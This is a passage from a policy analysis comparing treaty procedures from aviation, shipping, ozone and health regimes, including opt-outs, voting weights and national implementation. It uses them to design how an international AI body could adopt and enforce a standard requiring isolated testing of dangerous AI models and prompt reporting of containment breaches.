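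The parties to the Montreal Protocol appear to have agreed every adjustment by consensus, without needing a vote. In 2007, for example, they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants. The voting clause may have helped, since a country that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to compromise. But affordable substitutes and money for poorer countries also made agreement easier, so we can't tell how much the clause contributed.

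The power is also narrow. The parties can use an adjustment to tighten a limit on a listed chemical, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Governments had to use this slower process in 2016 to phase down another family of refrigerants, the HFCs. States may be willing to give up their opt-out when they know roughly what they could lose. An AI treaty could let members shorten the 72-hour reporting deadline by adjustment, but few governments would let others impose new duties on them the same way.

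### The rules in a 60-member body

| Procedure | Votes needed to adopt | Objections that stop the standard | If State A objects and loses | Earliest effect after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 10 of 15 council members | 31 of 60 members | The standard binds it, apart from any differences it may file | About three months |
| Shipping (SOLAS) | 40 if all members vote, but only 14 if 20 attend and vote | 21 members, or members with half of an agreed weight | The standard does not bind it | 18 months |
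| Ozone | 40 if all members vote, with a majority in each of two groups | None after adoption | The standard binds it | About six months |

If each state has one vote, State A cannot block the containment standard alone under any of these rules. Under the aviation rule, it would need 30 allies to overturn the decision of ten council members. Under the shipping rule, it would need only 20, and even without allies it could avoid being bound by the standard.

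The effect of the ozone rule depends on how the treaty defines the two groups. The natural division for AI would be between states that host frontier developers and states that don't. If six members were hosts, four of them would have to agree, which seems fair protection for the countries that would bear most of the cost. But if the US and China were the only hosts, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. The founders could define the host group more broadly, perhaps by including countries with large data centres or smaller developers.

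The aviation rule looks best for adopting the containment standard's duty to isolate tests, because it covers State A and takes effect quickly. The ozone rule suits later changes to how many hours the reporting deadline allows. The shipping rule is weaker, but more governments might be willing to join a treaty that contained it.

### The fight over the Net-Zero Framework

The IMO's procedure has recently faced a much harder test. Its proposed Net-Zero Framework would limit greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. Supporters wanted to add it to Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, which has its own version of tacit acceptance. Annex VI has 108 parties, according to ENGINE, a news service for the ship-fuel market. Two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt an amendment. The parties then have ten months to object. The amendment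 takes effect six months after that period ends, unless a third of the parties, or states with half the world's shipping tonnage, have objected.

The IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16 in April 2025, with adoption due that October. Approval and adoption are separate steps, which gives governments time to study the text. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, called the schedule "a rather ambitious timeline with no room for deviation". If the October vote had gone ahead and succeeded, the rules would have entered into force on 1 March 2027, according to the Mærsk Mc-Kinney Møller Center for Zero Carbon Shipping's *Countdown how the IMO process works for the NZF*.

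The United States used the gap to campaign against the framework. In August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues announced in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* that the US would not accept any environmental agreement that unfairly burdened it. On 10 October, days before the meeting, US officials said they were considering retaliation against countries that supported the plan. According to gCaptain, the options included bans on their ships entering US ports, visa restrictions, fees, and sanctions on officials.

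The US also asked the committee to switch from tacit to explicit acceptance before the final vote, according to Lloyd's List. Under tacit acceptance, opponents would have needed objections from 36 of the 108 parties, or from states with half the tonnage, to block the framework. Under explicit acceptance, supporters would have needed formal acceptances from 72 parties with at least half the tonnage, so 37 governments could have blocked it by doing nothing. MARPOL lets the committee choose explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment. The draft text still contained both options when the meeting ended, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

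The committee never decided between them. On 17 October 2025, Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). Adjourning needed only a simple majority, and states with no vote on the framework itself could take part. Of the 127 delegations that voted or abstained, at least 19 came from states outside Annex VI.

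Supporters of the framework might have lost a vote on adoption anyway. If the 49 countries that opposed the Saudi motion to adjourn had voted for the framework and the 57 that backed the motion had voted against it, the framework would have fallen 22 votes short of the 71 it needed. Some of the 57 might have supported the framework if the motion had failed. Before the vote on the motion, Brazil's delegate warned that a delay would amount to rejection.

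The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization* credits the US with stopping the framework. US pressure probably mattered a lot to small states that depend on American ports. It less convincingly explains the position of China, which voted for the draft in April but backed the adjournment in October, along with India and Panama. Japan, Greece and Cyprus, which also have large shipping industries and had supported the draft, abstained.

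The extra year did not produce an agreement. In March 2026 the US asked the IMO to stop considering the framework altogether, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reported that, after talks in September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system of charges and rewards. That would be enough to adopt the framework if all of those states were able and willing to vote.

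The IMO had reserved 4 December for the adjourned session on its Net-Zero Framework but then gave the day to ordinary committee talks, so no vote was held, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, asked delegates for a measure "agreed by all". On 4 December members deferred adoption for a second time, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

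They did approve an outline as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes it as weaker than the framework. The outline replaces two sets of emissions targets with a single set that splits later, on a date still to be decided. It also lets companies that miss a target invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into a common fund. Talks resume in April 2027, and the rules would now start in 2029 at the earliest.

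The same procedure still works for less contentious rules. In spring 2026 the committee adopted strict limits on air pollution from ships in a new zone in the north-east Atlantic. The limits are due to enter into force on 1 September 2027, 16 months after the meeting, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026).

The framework never reached the tacit acceptance stage, so the dispute is weak evidence about whether governments would have objected then. Opponents did try to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, which suggests that they took the rule seriously. Lloyd's List warned that the switch would set a dangerous precedent for all the IMO's future rules. An AI treaty could prevent such a switch by fixing the acceptance procedure in its main text, as SOLAS does for its technical amendments. It could also require a two-thirds vote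 to postpone adoption for more than a month, so that a narrow majority could not shelve a standard without voting on its content.

Some delegations argued in November that compulsory payments do not belong in MARPOL Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker. Their objection was reasonable, since governments that agree to update engine rules by tacit acceptance may not have expected to create a global charge that way. An AI council could avoid this dispute by keeping taxes and levies out of its technical annex. A containment standard would still face some political opposition, because it would be expensive for some developers.

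No voting rule can stop a powerful country from threatening the governments that vote. A secret ballot would make it harder to punish individual governments, but it would also hide their votes from their own parliaments. For rules as important as these, letting parliaments see the votes seems to matter more than shielding governments from retaliation.

### What happens if computing power counts as votes

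In shipping, the tonnage test protects states with large fleets without giving any of them a veto. Liberia has the largest fleet under its flag, but this is less than a fifth of world tonnage. The obvious equivalent in AI is computing power, which is far more concentrated. Suppose the treaty lets members with at least half of the group's computing power block a standard. On the Paris Peace Forum's estimate of national shares, the result depends on who joins:

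| Who joins | Largest holder | Its share of the members' computing power | Can it block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state | United States | 75% | Yes |
| Every state except the US | China | 15 of 25 points, or 60% | Yes |
| Every state except the US and China | European Union | 5 of 10 points, or 50% | Yes, if its 27 governments act together |

If fewer states joined, the largest holder's share would be higher. A body that copied the shipping rule would therefore give the US a veto if it joined, and would probably give China one if the US stayed out. In a 60-member body, the EU's 27 governments could block a standard by number alone, because the shipping rule would require only 21 objections.

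Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% would stop the US from adopting a standard alone. But by these figures it would need only one partner with 5%, and it could still block any standard, because the other members could never reach 80% without it. The founders could instead weight votes by the square root of computing power, which narrows the gap between large and small holders. If the 5% outside the US, China and the EU were split equally among five countries, and the EU voted as one member, the US would have about 44% of the weighted votes, and the US and China together about 63%. With a 50% threshold, the two could block a standard together, but neither could alone.

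A simpler solution would be to keep the 50% test but require at least four objecting states. The EU has a similar rule for many of its decisions, so that two or three big countries cannot block them by population alone. The US could probably find three allies, though it would have to persuade them in public.

Computing power is also hard to count. Ship registers record tonnage, but companies can keep the size and use of their data centres secret. An American company might own computers in the Gulf and rent them to a developer in Europe, and the treaty would have to decide which country got the votes. Weighting votes by computing power also rewards governments for building more data centres, which is a strange incentive in a safety treaty.

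The best argument for giving the US a veto, like the one it holds at the International Monetary Fund, is that it might otherwise refuse to join. As a member with a veto, it would still have to follow any standard it let through, which is better than having no obligations. But the veto would let the country with the most to contain block any containment standard. A safer design would offer large hosts reserved council seats and more time to comply, and would count objections by state. The IMO dispute suggests that the US would still have plenty of influence under those rules.

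### How long adoption takes

If the council adopted the containment standard on 1 January 2027, the earliest it could take effect would be April 2027 under the aviation timetable, around July 2027 under the ozone timetable, May 2028 under the MARPOL timetable and July 2028 under the SOLAS timetable. These dates don't include the time governments need to draft the standard.

Preparing even a modest standard can take much longer than the waiting period. In 2016 ICAO's members asked for work on electronic licences for pilots and other staff, as an optional alternative to paper ones. ICAO studied their feasibility, set up a task force and consulted governments, and the resulting rules were due to apply in November 2022.

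The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2026) lists a group of shipping rules that took effect on 1 January 2026. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the oldest on 10 November 2022 and the newest on 23 May 2024, so the wait ranged from about 19 months to just over three years. The Committee adopted the oldest rules three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If an AI body had adopted a chatbot standard on the same day as those rules and followed the same timetable, the standard would have taken effect after developers had moved on to agents.

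Long waiting periods make sense in shipping. Large ships last about 25 years, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026), and a shipyard cannot easily redesign one that is half built. SOLAS normally applies structural changes only to ships whose construction starts after the rules take effect. AI developers replace models much faster than shipowners replace ships, and they can disconnect a test machine from the internet in an afternoon, although building a secure facility takes longer. Three months therefore seems enough for the basic duties in the containment standard. Applying the standard only to new models, as shipping does with new ships, would be a mistake if dangerous older models were still being tested.

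A short deadline also puts pressure on governments that need a new law before they can comply. According to EU Monitor, ICAO's internal rules allow some papers to arrive only 24 hours before a Council session and others no more than ten days before. The European Commission complained that this made it hard for EU governments to agree a legal position in time. An AI body should publish its drafts weeks before a vote, except in an emergency.

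### Acting in an emergency

A minimum waiting period can slow the response to a disaster, as it did in shipping. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used SOLAS to create a new security code for ships and ports. They adopted it in December 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2004, nearly three years after the attacks. Although they were motivated to act, Article VIII of SOLAS required at least 18 months between adoption and entry into force.

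Aviation has acted much faster. On 22 February 2016, ICAO's Council banned passenger planes from carrying lithium-ion batteries as cargo because of the fire risk. The ban took effect on 1 April, less than six weeks later. The Council could move this quickly because it changed the Technical Instructions, a detailed manual that Annex 18 already requires states to follow, instead of amending an annex. The ban was also meant to be temporary, until engineers developed safer packaging.

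An AI council could have a similar power. Suppose a model escapes through a flaw in testing software that developers in many countries use. The council might need 12 of its 15 votes to order members to suspend its use, and the order could take effect within three days. It would expire after 180 days unless the council adopted a permanent standard in the normal way. The treaty should stop the council from repeatedly renewing the order, which would let it avoid the normal procedure indefinitely.

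Some governments would fear that rivals could use this power to hold back a successful developer. That fear would be reasonable if the council could order a company to stop all training. It would be safer to let the council suspend only a specific tool or test method, and to make every member follow the same order. A government that thought the evidence was weak could demand an independent review within the 180 days. The council would also need enough technical staff to tell a real emergency from an ordinary fault, or it might use the power too late or too often.

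### Broad standards and detailed guidance

The council could avoid many amendments by writing standards that specify what developers must achieve and leaving the method to guidance. ICAO did this in its 2022 package. According to the European Commission, one aim was to replace references to particular cockpit systems, such as head-up displays, with wording that would still fit later technology. Information about these systems is now in a separate manual. After a review of recent accidents, the package also upgraded a recommendation on ground-proximity warnings in some smaller aircraft to a standard.

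The binding rule in the containment standard could require that a model under test cannot reach any outside network, and that someone independent of the developer checks this before the test begins. The guidance could explain how to set up the network, which software has known flaws, and how to test the barriers. The council could then update the guidance every month without asking 60 governments to accept a new standard.

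But states have no duty to tell ICAO whether they follow its guidance. If the important details of AI containment were only in guidance, State A could ignore them without telling anyone. It could also claim that a weak test environment met the broad standard, and the council would have trouble proving otherwise. A requirement that a test environment "cannot reach any outside network" is clear enough to check, whereas a duty to use "appropriate safeguards" would let each government decide what was appropriate.

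Under the IMO's compromise, ships must carry an energy-efficiency plan that takes the organisation's guidelines into account. The committee changed those guidelines twice in 2024 by resolution, without amending the treaty. A similar rule could require AI developers to follow the current guidance or show that their own methods are at least as secure. This would leave room for better methods and put the burden of proof on developers, who know most about their own systems.

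For a few details, such as which test software is unsafe, the council may want a binding manual like ICAO's Technical Instructions. It would have to use the manual carefully, because changes to it can bind members without the usual chance to object. The treaty could let the manual specify how to carry out a duty that is already in a standard, but not create new duties. The manual could then ban a faulty network tool, but forbidding developers to test a whole class of models would need a new standard and a normal vote.

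## Setting the terms of the opt-out

Under the aviation rule, ten council members could adopt the containment standard over State A's objection. State A could then file a difference, a formal notice of how its own rules or practice depart from the standard. The founders of the AI body must decide which differences State A may file, how long they last and who can challenge them. Aviation rules let states file almost any difference at any time, while the World Health Organization (WHO) lets members refuse a rule only before a deadline.

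### What Article 38 asks of a state

Aviation's opt-out is Article 38 of the Chicago Convention (United Nations, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1948). A state can opt out of a standard if it finds the standard impracticable or "deems it necessary" to have different rules. The state makes that judgement itself and Article 38 does not require it to give reasons. Neither ICAO nor any other member can refuse the opt-out.

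A state must file a difference even when its rules are stricter than the standard. ICAO's guidance, which the European Commission summarised in a March 2025 proposal, sorts differences into three categories. Category A is for stricter national rules, Category B is for rules that work differently without necessarily adding an obligation, and Category C is for rules that are weaker than the standard or missing. If State A's parliament never passed a law on isolated testing, State A would have to file a Category C difference. Article 38 covers practice as well as law, so a state that has the right law but never applies it should also file one, though few governments are likely to do so.

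A state whose rules differ from a standard must notify ICAO immediately. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules has 60 days from adoption to give notice or explain what it plans to do. The Council must then tell all the other members immediately. If an AI council copied this timetable and adopted the containment standard on 1 January 2027, notices would be due by 2 March, about a month before the standard took effect. States can file notices through an ICAO website. They must also publish significant differences in their national aviation handbooks, where airlines and pilots can find them.

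Filing notice releases a state only from the part of the standard it names. It must still follow the rest, and Article 37 commits it to seek the highest practicable degree of uniformity. Other countries may refuse to admit any of its aircraft that fall short of the standard. A state that departs from a standard without giving notice breaks the convention, and the Council must report the breach to the other members.

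Some lawyers doubt that a standard with such an easy exit is binding at all. The EU's governments consider ICAO standards binding, but only within the limits of Articles 37 and 38, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025). In practice, a state has to comply unless it has filed a difference. Article 38 sets no closing date for filing, so a state could follow a standard for ten years and then file a difference when the standard began to cost it money.

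### No differences over the high seas

No country has sovereignty over the middle of the Atlantic, so Article 12 of the convention sets the law for planes flying there. It provides that over the high seas "the rules in force shall be those established under this Convention".

A filed difference describes a gap between a standard and a state's own rules. States have no rules of their own for this airspace, so they have nothing to apply instead of ICAO's. The rule is also practical, because planes from dozens of countries share the same ocean routes and could collide if each followed its own country's rules on altitude or right of way.

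Under Article 12, the ICAO Council's rules of the air apply to every member's civil aircraft over the high seas, with no opt-out. This unusual power covers only how planes fly and manoeuvre, so a state can still file differences on pilots' licences or aircraft design, even for planes that cross oceans. Each state also remains responsible for enforcing the rules for planes on its register.

The convention doesn't cover military, customs or police aircraft, except that governments must consider the safety of civil planes when they write rules for those aircraft. Governments would probably want a similar exception for military AI labs, which would amount to a very large opt-out that no government would have to file.

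AI has no obvious equivalent of the high seas, because almost every computer is in some country's territory. That includes the machine in State A that runs a dangerous test. State A can plainly set its own rules for that machine, so the legal reasoning behind Article 12 does not carry over to AI. The practical reasoning still applies, because an AI system that escapes from the test can reach networks that every country shares. This is a good argument for allowing no differences on isolation, but the treaty would have to rule them out expressly.

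### How the EU files its differences

The EU is only an observer at ICAO, but EU law covers much of what ICAO regulates. If each of the 27 member governments described the same EU regulation in its own words, ICAO could receive 27 versions of one difference. Under a procedure that began in 2023, the governments agree on the text before they send it to ICAO.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, prepares the differences with national experts. The Commission submits a document to the governments at least two months before ICAO's deadline, and a working party of national officials generally examines it at two meetings. Each government then files the agreed text.

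The European Commission used this procedure twice between 2023 and June 2025, for ten differences in all, according to its *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025). The second submission was late. The EU had expected to update its own rules on aeronautical charts and information before new ICAO standards applied on 28 November 2024, but EASA fell behind, and the governments approved the notice three weeks after that date. The report still concludes that all the governments were able to file "without undue delays", which seems too favourable given the late notice.

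Later in 2025 the governments used a separate decision to file differences on CORSIA, ICAO's carbon-offsetting scheme, which requires airlines to offset part of their emissions from international flights by cancelling carbon credits. The EU has its own system, in which airlines surrender emission allowances. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2090* (2025) sets the exact wording every member state must file. According to the notice, airlines meet their offsetting duty by surrendering allowances under the regional system for flights within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and between it and Switzerland or the UK.

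The governments labelled this difference Category A, meaning stricter than the standard. The label is defensible, because according to the Commission, flights within the area emitted 49.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2022 and airlines received free allowances for only 23.1 million. ICAO's scheme would have required them to offset about 5 million tonnes in 2024. But the EU chose the label itself, and it also softened the wording of the notice. The Commission's draft stated that these flights "are not subject to offsetting requirements", while in the final notice the EU claims that its system ensures compliance. An AI body should expect governments to describe their own differences just as favourably.

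Other parts of the same filing are less flattering. The EU exempts from emissions monitoring some flights that ICAO does not, such as those for scientific research or aircraft testing, and it labelled this exemption Category C, "partially implemented". The draft also included very small differences, such as an EU reporting deadline one month earlier than ICAO's, but the final decision left that one out.

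The governments had until 10 December 2025 to file, although the revised standard had applied since 1 January 2024. They had waited for the EU to finish its own rules, and their notices on the scheme's first edition already covered the main differences, but a wait of almost two years would be far too long for AI. The Commission estimates that the EU takes two to three months or more to agree a position internally, so Article 38's 60-day deadline would be tight for any AI rule that EU law covered.

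### How well filing works

ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a 2013 paper for the assembly of all its members, called the state of filing "far from satisfactory". ICAO was also slow to publish the differences that states filed. At the time it printed them in supplements to its annexes, and in some instances these appeared an average of 22 months after a new rule had started to apply, with delays ranging from eight to 45 months. Most supplements were out of date, which the paper suggested may have discouraged states from filing promptly.

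Most governments that failed to file properly had no effective procedure for finding differences, and 52% of the states that ICAO had audited had no formal training programme for the staff involved. ICAO was also changing its rules faster than many ministries could check them, and officials who worked in other languages had to translate each rule before comparing it with national law.

One cause the paper identified was ICAO's move towards standards that set a goal and leave the method open, which made it harder for states to tell whether they complied. This matters a lot for AI because a vague containment standard could leave State A unaware that it had a difference to file.

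ICAO responded by moving states to online filing. A draft resolution attached to the paper also encouraged governments to give their reasons for a difference and the date by which they would comply, though only as guidance.

No later figure for all ICAO members seems to be public, so it is hard to know how much the delays have shrunk. Online filing appears to have become routine, at least in Europe, where the 2025 carbon decision required all 27 EU governments to use it. ICAO's auditors have become quite demanding. In early 2025 they faulted EASA for unreported differences from recommended practices, although Article 38 covers only standards. The Commission had tried to include some of these differences in its late 2024 submission, but the governments removed them because they fell outside the agreed procedure.

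A ministry must still work out how its national rules differ from the international standards before it can fill in the online form. ECAC's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* describes a workshop on this problem held by the European Civil Aviation Conference, a regional body. Officials compared ways to track ICAO's rules against national law and to find differences scattered across several agencies. Differences from AI standards may be easier to find at first, since a new body would have a few standards rather than 19 annexes. The body could publish each notice on the day it arrived.

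Some details should stay private. The 2013 paper called for more openness about differences but made an exception for aviation security, where a list of weaknesses could help attackers. An AI body could tell the public that State A allows tests on connected networks, but not which labs run them or how the labs' defences work.

### The WHO's deadline

The International Health Regulations are the WHO's main rules on the spread of disease. Under the WHO's constitution, the assembly of all members can adopt regulations that bind every member except those that notify a rejection or a reservation in time. A state that rejects an amendment is not bound by it, much like a state that objects to a shipping amendment under SOLAS. A state that makes a reservation accepts the rules with stated exceptions.

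Other states cannot block a rejection, but they can challenge a reservation. Under Article 62, a reservation must be compatible with the object and purpose of the regulations, and other states have six months to object. The reservation stands unless at least a third of them object, in which case the WHO asks the reserving state to withdraw it within three months. If that state refuses, the question goes to the assembly, which can reject the reservation by majority vote as incompatible with the regulations.

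If the assembly rejects a state's reservation, the rules do not apply to that state until it withdraws the reservation. A state that wanted to escape one duty therefore escapes all the new ones, so the rejection hardly penalizes it. Under an AI treaty, the state should instead remain bound by the whole standard when the other members reject its difference.

The deadline is the better feature of the WHO's design. Suppose State C has no frontier developers when the council adopts the containment standard, so it raises no objection. Three years later, a large developer opens there. State C could then file a difference under the aviation rule to protect its new industry, but under a WHO-style deadline it would already be bound.

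In 2024 the WHO's members adopted by consensus amendments to the International Health Regulations that created a new category, "pandemic emergency", for the worst outbreaks, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025), which carries a Reuters report. The deadline for refusing the amendments was 19 July 2025. The day before, the US health secretary and secretary of state announced that the United States formally rejected them (Kennedy and Rubio, 2025, *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy*). Italy's health minister also declined them in a letter dated 18 July, according to 9colonne's *WHO USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*.

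The US health department claimed in a press release (HHS, 2025) that the amended rules would let the WHO order lockdowns. A British health minister had told Parliament four days earlier that nobody had proposed such a power during the negotiations. Dalton (2025) explained in *International Health Regulations amendments* that the WHO's emergency recommendations are not binding and that each state decides its own response. Dalton's account fits the regulations much better, but this made no legal difference because a state can reject an amendment for a bad reason or for no reason.

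The rejection exempted the US from the new duties, while the amendments took effect for most other members that September. The US had already given notice that it was leaving the WHO, but the State Department said the amendments would have bound it anyway, according to The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*. One likely reason is that the withdrawal only took effect in January 2026. The US stayed under the older version of the regulations until then, and its obligations under them since leaving are less clear. There is little public evidence that the rejection has changed how any country handles an outbreak, though there has not yet been a pandemic under the new rules.

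The period for refusing the amendments ran for ten months from September 2024, and a new US president took office in the middle of it. If the period had been only 60 days, the previous administration, which had joined the consensus, would have made the decision. That might have produced a more stable rule, but it would also have bound a newly elected government to amendments it strongly opposed. For AI, the need for speed seems to favour a deadline of two or three months.

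### When a warning is enough

Opt-outs make fast votes easier to accept, and they also let members know which governments will depart from a standard. A government with no lawful way to differ may accept the standard and quietly ignore it, and other members would then know less than if it had filed a difference.

An opt-out notice is useful only to the extent that people can act on it. A pilot who reads about a country's unusual altitude rule can follow it when flying there. A hospital abroad that learns State A does not isolate dangerous tests can do little except improve its general security. Other governments could press State A to change, or prepare to respond to an escape, but the notice would not make the tests safer. Aviation's generous opt-out is therefore a poor model for isolation rules, even if it works well for aviation.

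Counting differences by state can also make them look unimportant. Suppose that six of the 60 members host all the frontier developers, and that all six file a difference on isolation. The body could report that 90% of its members apply the standard in full, yet the standard would cover no frontier tests. This outcome is plausible because the host states' developers are the ones who would pay for isolation, and once one host state has filed, the others have a competitive reason to do the same.

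The best argument for allowing an opt-out is that a state without one may leave the body or never join. If State A stays and files a difference on isolation, it still has to report breaches within 72 hours, which a non-member does not. Early reports could help other countries contain an escape. But State A could also advertise its labs as covered by an international safety standard while ignoring the most important part of it. If State A will accept only reporting, the body could offer it a separate reporting agreement and keep the containment standard intact.

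Under Article 38, a single notice both informs other members and excuses the state that files it. An AI treaty could separate these functions by giving each state a permanent duty to disclose every departure from the standard, but letting only some disclosures release it from the obligation to comply. Few governments like to report their own breaches, but regular audits would give them a reason to, especially if the treaty body were more lenient about breaches that states disclosed than about those that auditors discovered.

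### Two differences from the containment standard

Suppose the standard includes an international form for reporting breaches, and State A files two differences. The first might read:

State A requires developers to report containment breaches within 72 hours on its national cyber-incident form. The form covers the same facts as the international form, in a different order.

This difference belongs in Category B and does no harm. The body's staff would have to copy the facts into their own system, which might take an hour, but State A could keep the form that its companies already use for other incidents. Refusing to allow the difference would annoy State A without improving safety.

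The second might read:

> State A does not require isolated environments for dangerous-capability tests. Developers may run these tests on networks connected to the internet if they monitor all traffic.

This difference belongs in Category C and defeats the purpose of the standard, although its wording is no longer than that of the first and sounds almost as reasonable. Isolation is meant to prevent a model from escaping. Monitoring may only reveal an escape after it has begun, and a capable model could do a lot of damage before anyone reacted. State A would probably still put the difference in Category B, as it would the first, arguing that monitoring is another way to reach the same goal.

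The founders could limit differences in several ways:

| Limit | Effect on the different form | Effect on the missing isolation |
|---|---|---|
| State A must give reasons | State A explains in a sentence | State A cites cost or competition, and the difference stands |
| Differences expire after 12 months | State A renews it each year, for little benefit | Connected tests continue for a year, or longer if State A can renew |
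| Other members can object | Probably nobody does | 20 of the other 59 members can force a vote |
| A core of duties allows no differences | State A may file, because the form is outside the core | The difference has no effect from the start |

Requiring countries to give a reason for opting out takes little effort and is worthwhile, even though a clever official can always produce one. If 20 poor countries explained that they lacked secure equipment, the council would know to offer help instead of criticism.

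Expiry dates suit problems that a state can fix. EU aviation law offers a precedent. Under the Commission's 2022 proposal for the filing procedure, a government that exempted a single firm, or granted an exemption of no more than eight months, only had to tell the Commission about any resulting difference. Longer exemptions of general application went to all the governments for discussion and approval, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)545*. An AI body could give a state six months to install secure equipment, but only if its developers paused their most dangerous tests in the meantime, because even six months of those tests without the equipment would be too long.

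Review by other members would catch differences that the treaty's drafters did not foresee. The WHO's one-third threshold seems about right, because it prevents a few rivals from blocking a harmless difference alone. But its timetable is much too slow for AI. The period for objections and the request to withdraw take nine months, and the state may then wait months more for the next assembly. An AI body could allow 30 days for objections and give the council another 30 to decide, with State A bound by the full standard until then. A technical panel should publish its opinion before the council votes, because governments might otherwise support their allies regardless of the merits.

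Of these limits, only a core with no opt-out stops the second difference on the day State A files it. The core should be short, because every duty in it gives some government another reason not to join. For the containment standard, the core could be the duties to isolate dangerous tests and to report breaches. The 72-hour deadline could be slightly flexible. A state whose law already gave companies four days could file that difference, but no state could extend the deadline to four months. Forms, record-keeping and the choice of inspector could stay outside the core, and states could file differences on them if they gave reasons and an end date.

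States have accepted strict terms like these for very dangerous technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its main articles and none to its annexes that would defeat its purpose, and 193 states have joined, including the US and China. But in 1998 the US Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an international inspection on national security grounds, although the convention gives members no right to refuse one. A ban on opt-outs in an AI treaty could fail in the same way if a member's domestic law exempted its government or developers.

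## Turning the standard into national law that developers must obey

Even if State A withdraws both of its differences and accepts the containment standard in full, its developer has no new duty until State A's own law creates one. Parliament could copy the standard into a statute, or pass a short act that refers to either a specific edition or whichever edition is current. State A could also let a regulator that licenses labs, or the officials who buy AI for the government, impose the duty.

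### Copying, referring, licensing and buying

Copying gives parliament the most control, because its members vote on every word, but it is slow. New York's governor signed an AI safety law in December 2025, and lawmakers then replaced much of it with text from California's law while keeping several provisions of their own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. If State A needed a year for each update and the council revised the standard annually, State A's developers would be following an old edition most of the time.

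A fixed reference is quicker to draft. State A's act could require developers to follow "the containment standard as adopted on 1 January 2027". The US Congress did this for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. It told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to follow the Montreal Protocol's phase-out schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", and no stricter one. With a fixed reference, State A's parliament knows exactly what it has approved, but it has to vote again whenever the council tightens the standard.

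With a moving reference, the act would require developers to follow the standard "as currently in force", and each new edition would bind them as soon as it took effect. Parliament would give up its vote on later changes, which some constitutions don't allow. The EU's AI Act contains a reasonable compromise, which lets the European Commission change the amount of computing power that triggers the strictest duties unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. State A could likewise give its parliament 60 days to reject a new edition.

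The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows a state office to let developers meet California's incident-reporting rules by following a federal law or guidance document instead, if that document is at least roughly as strict. The office must withdraw this permission if the federal document no longer qualifies. Adding "or international" to this clause would let California accept reports under the containment standard without rewriting its law.

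Licensing is the fastest compulsory method. A regulator could require a licence for dangerous-capability tests, make isolation a condition, and change the conditions by letter when engineers find a new flaw. Parliament would vote only on the regulator's powers, and companies would negotiate the details with officials in private. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This is a little like a licence, though the statement covers ownership and contact details rather than safety.

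A government can use procurement to enforce the standard without a new statute. It can refuse to buy from developers that do not isolate their tests, and write this condition into its next contract. The condition binds only companies that want government contracts, and the public may never see the terms. Contracts can also weaken the law. California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so one clause in a defence contract could excuse a developer from a state safety duty.

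State A would do best to put the duties to isolate tests and report breaches in a statute, and to let a regulator update the technical details subject to parliament's veto. Until the statute passes, the state could impose these duties through its procurement contracts.

### When a company's own promise binds it

California also makes voluntary standards partly binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to "incorporating" international standards. It doesn't have to adopt any, but it must comply with its own framework, and each failure can cost it up to $1 million. A developer that wrote "we follow the containment standard" in its framework would therefore be legally required in California to follow it, even if the US never joined the treaty.

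This could happen in a day, but unelected people would make the decision. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) warns that AI providers increasingly set the standards used to measure their own systems. The developer could also rewrite its framework later, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The rule is hardest on companies that promise a lot, because they have more commitments to break.

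### An American court and an international decision

Even a statute that refers to a treaty may not cover decisions the treaty's members make later. The leading US case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

The Montreal Protocol banned developed countries from producing methyl bromide after 2004, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed to allow. In March 2004 the parties let the United States use 8,942 tonnes in 2005. Up to 7,659 tonnes of this could be new production, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. One condition they had already agreed on was that governments should allow new production only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their need for methyl bromide.

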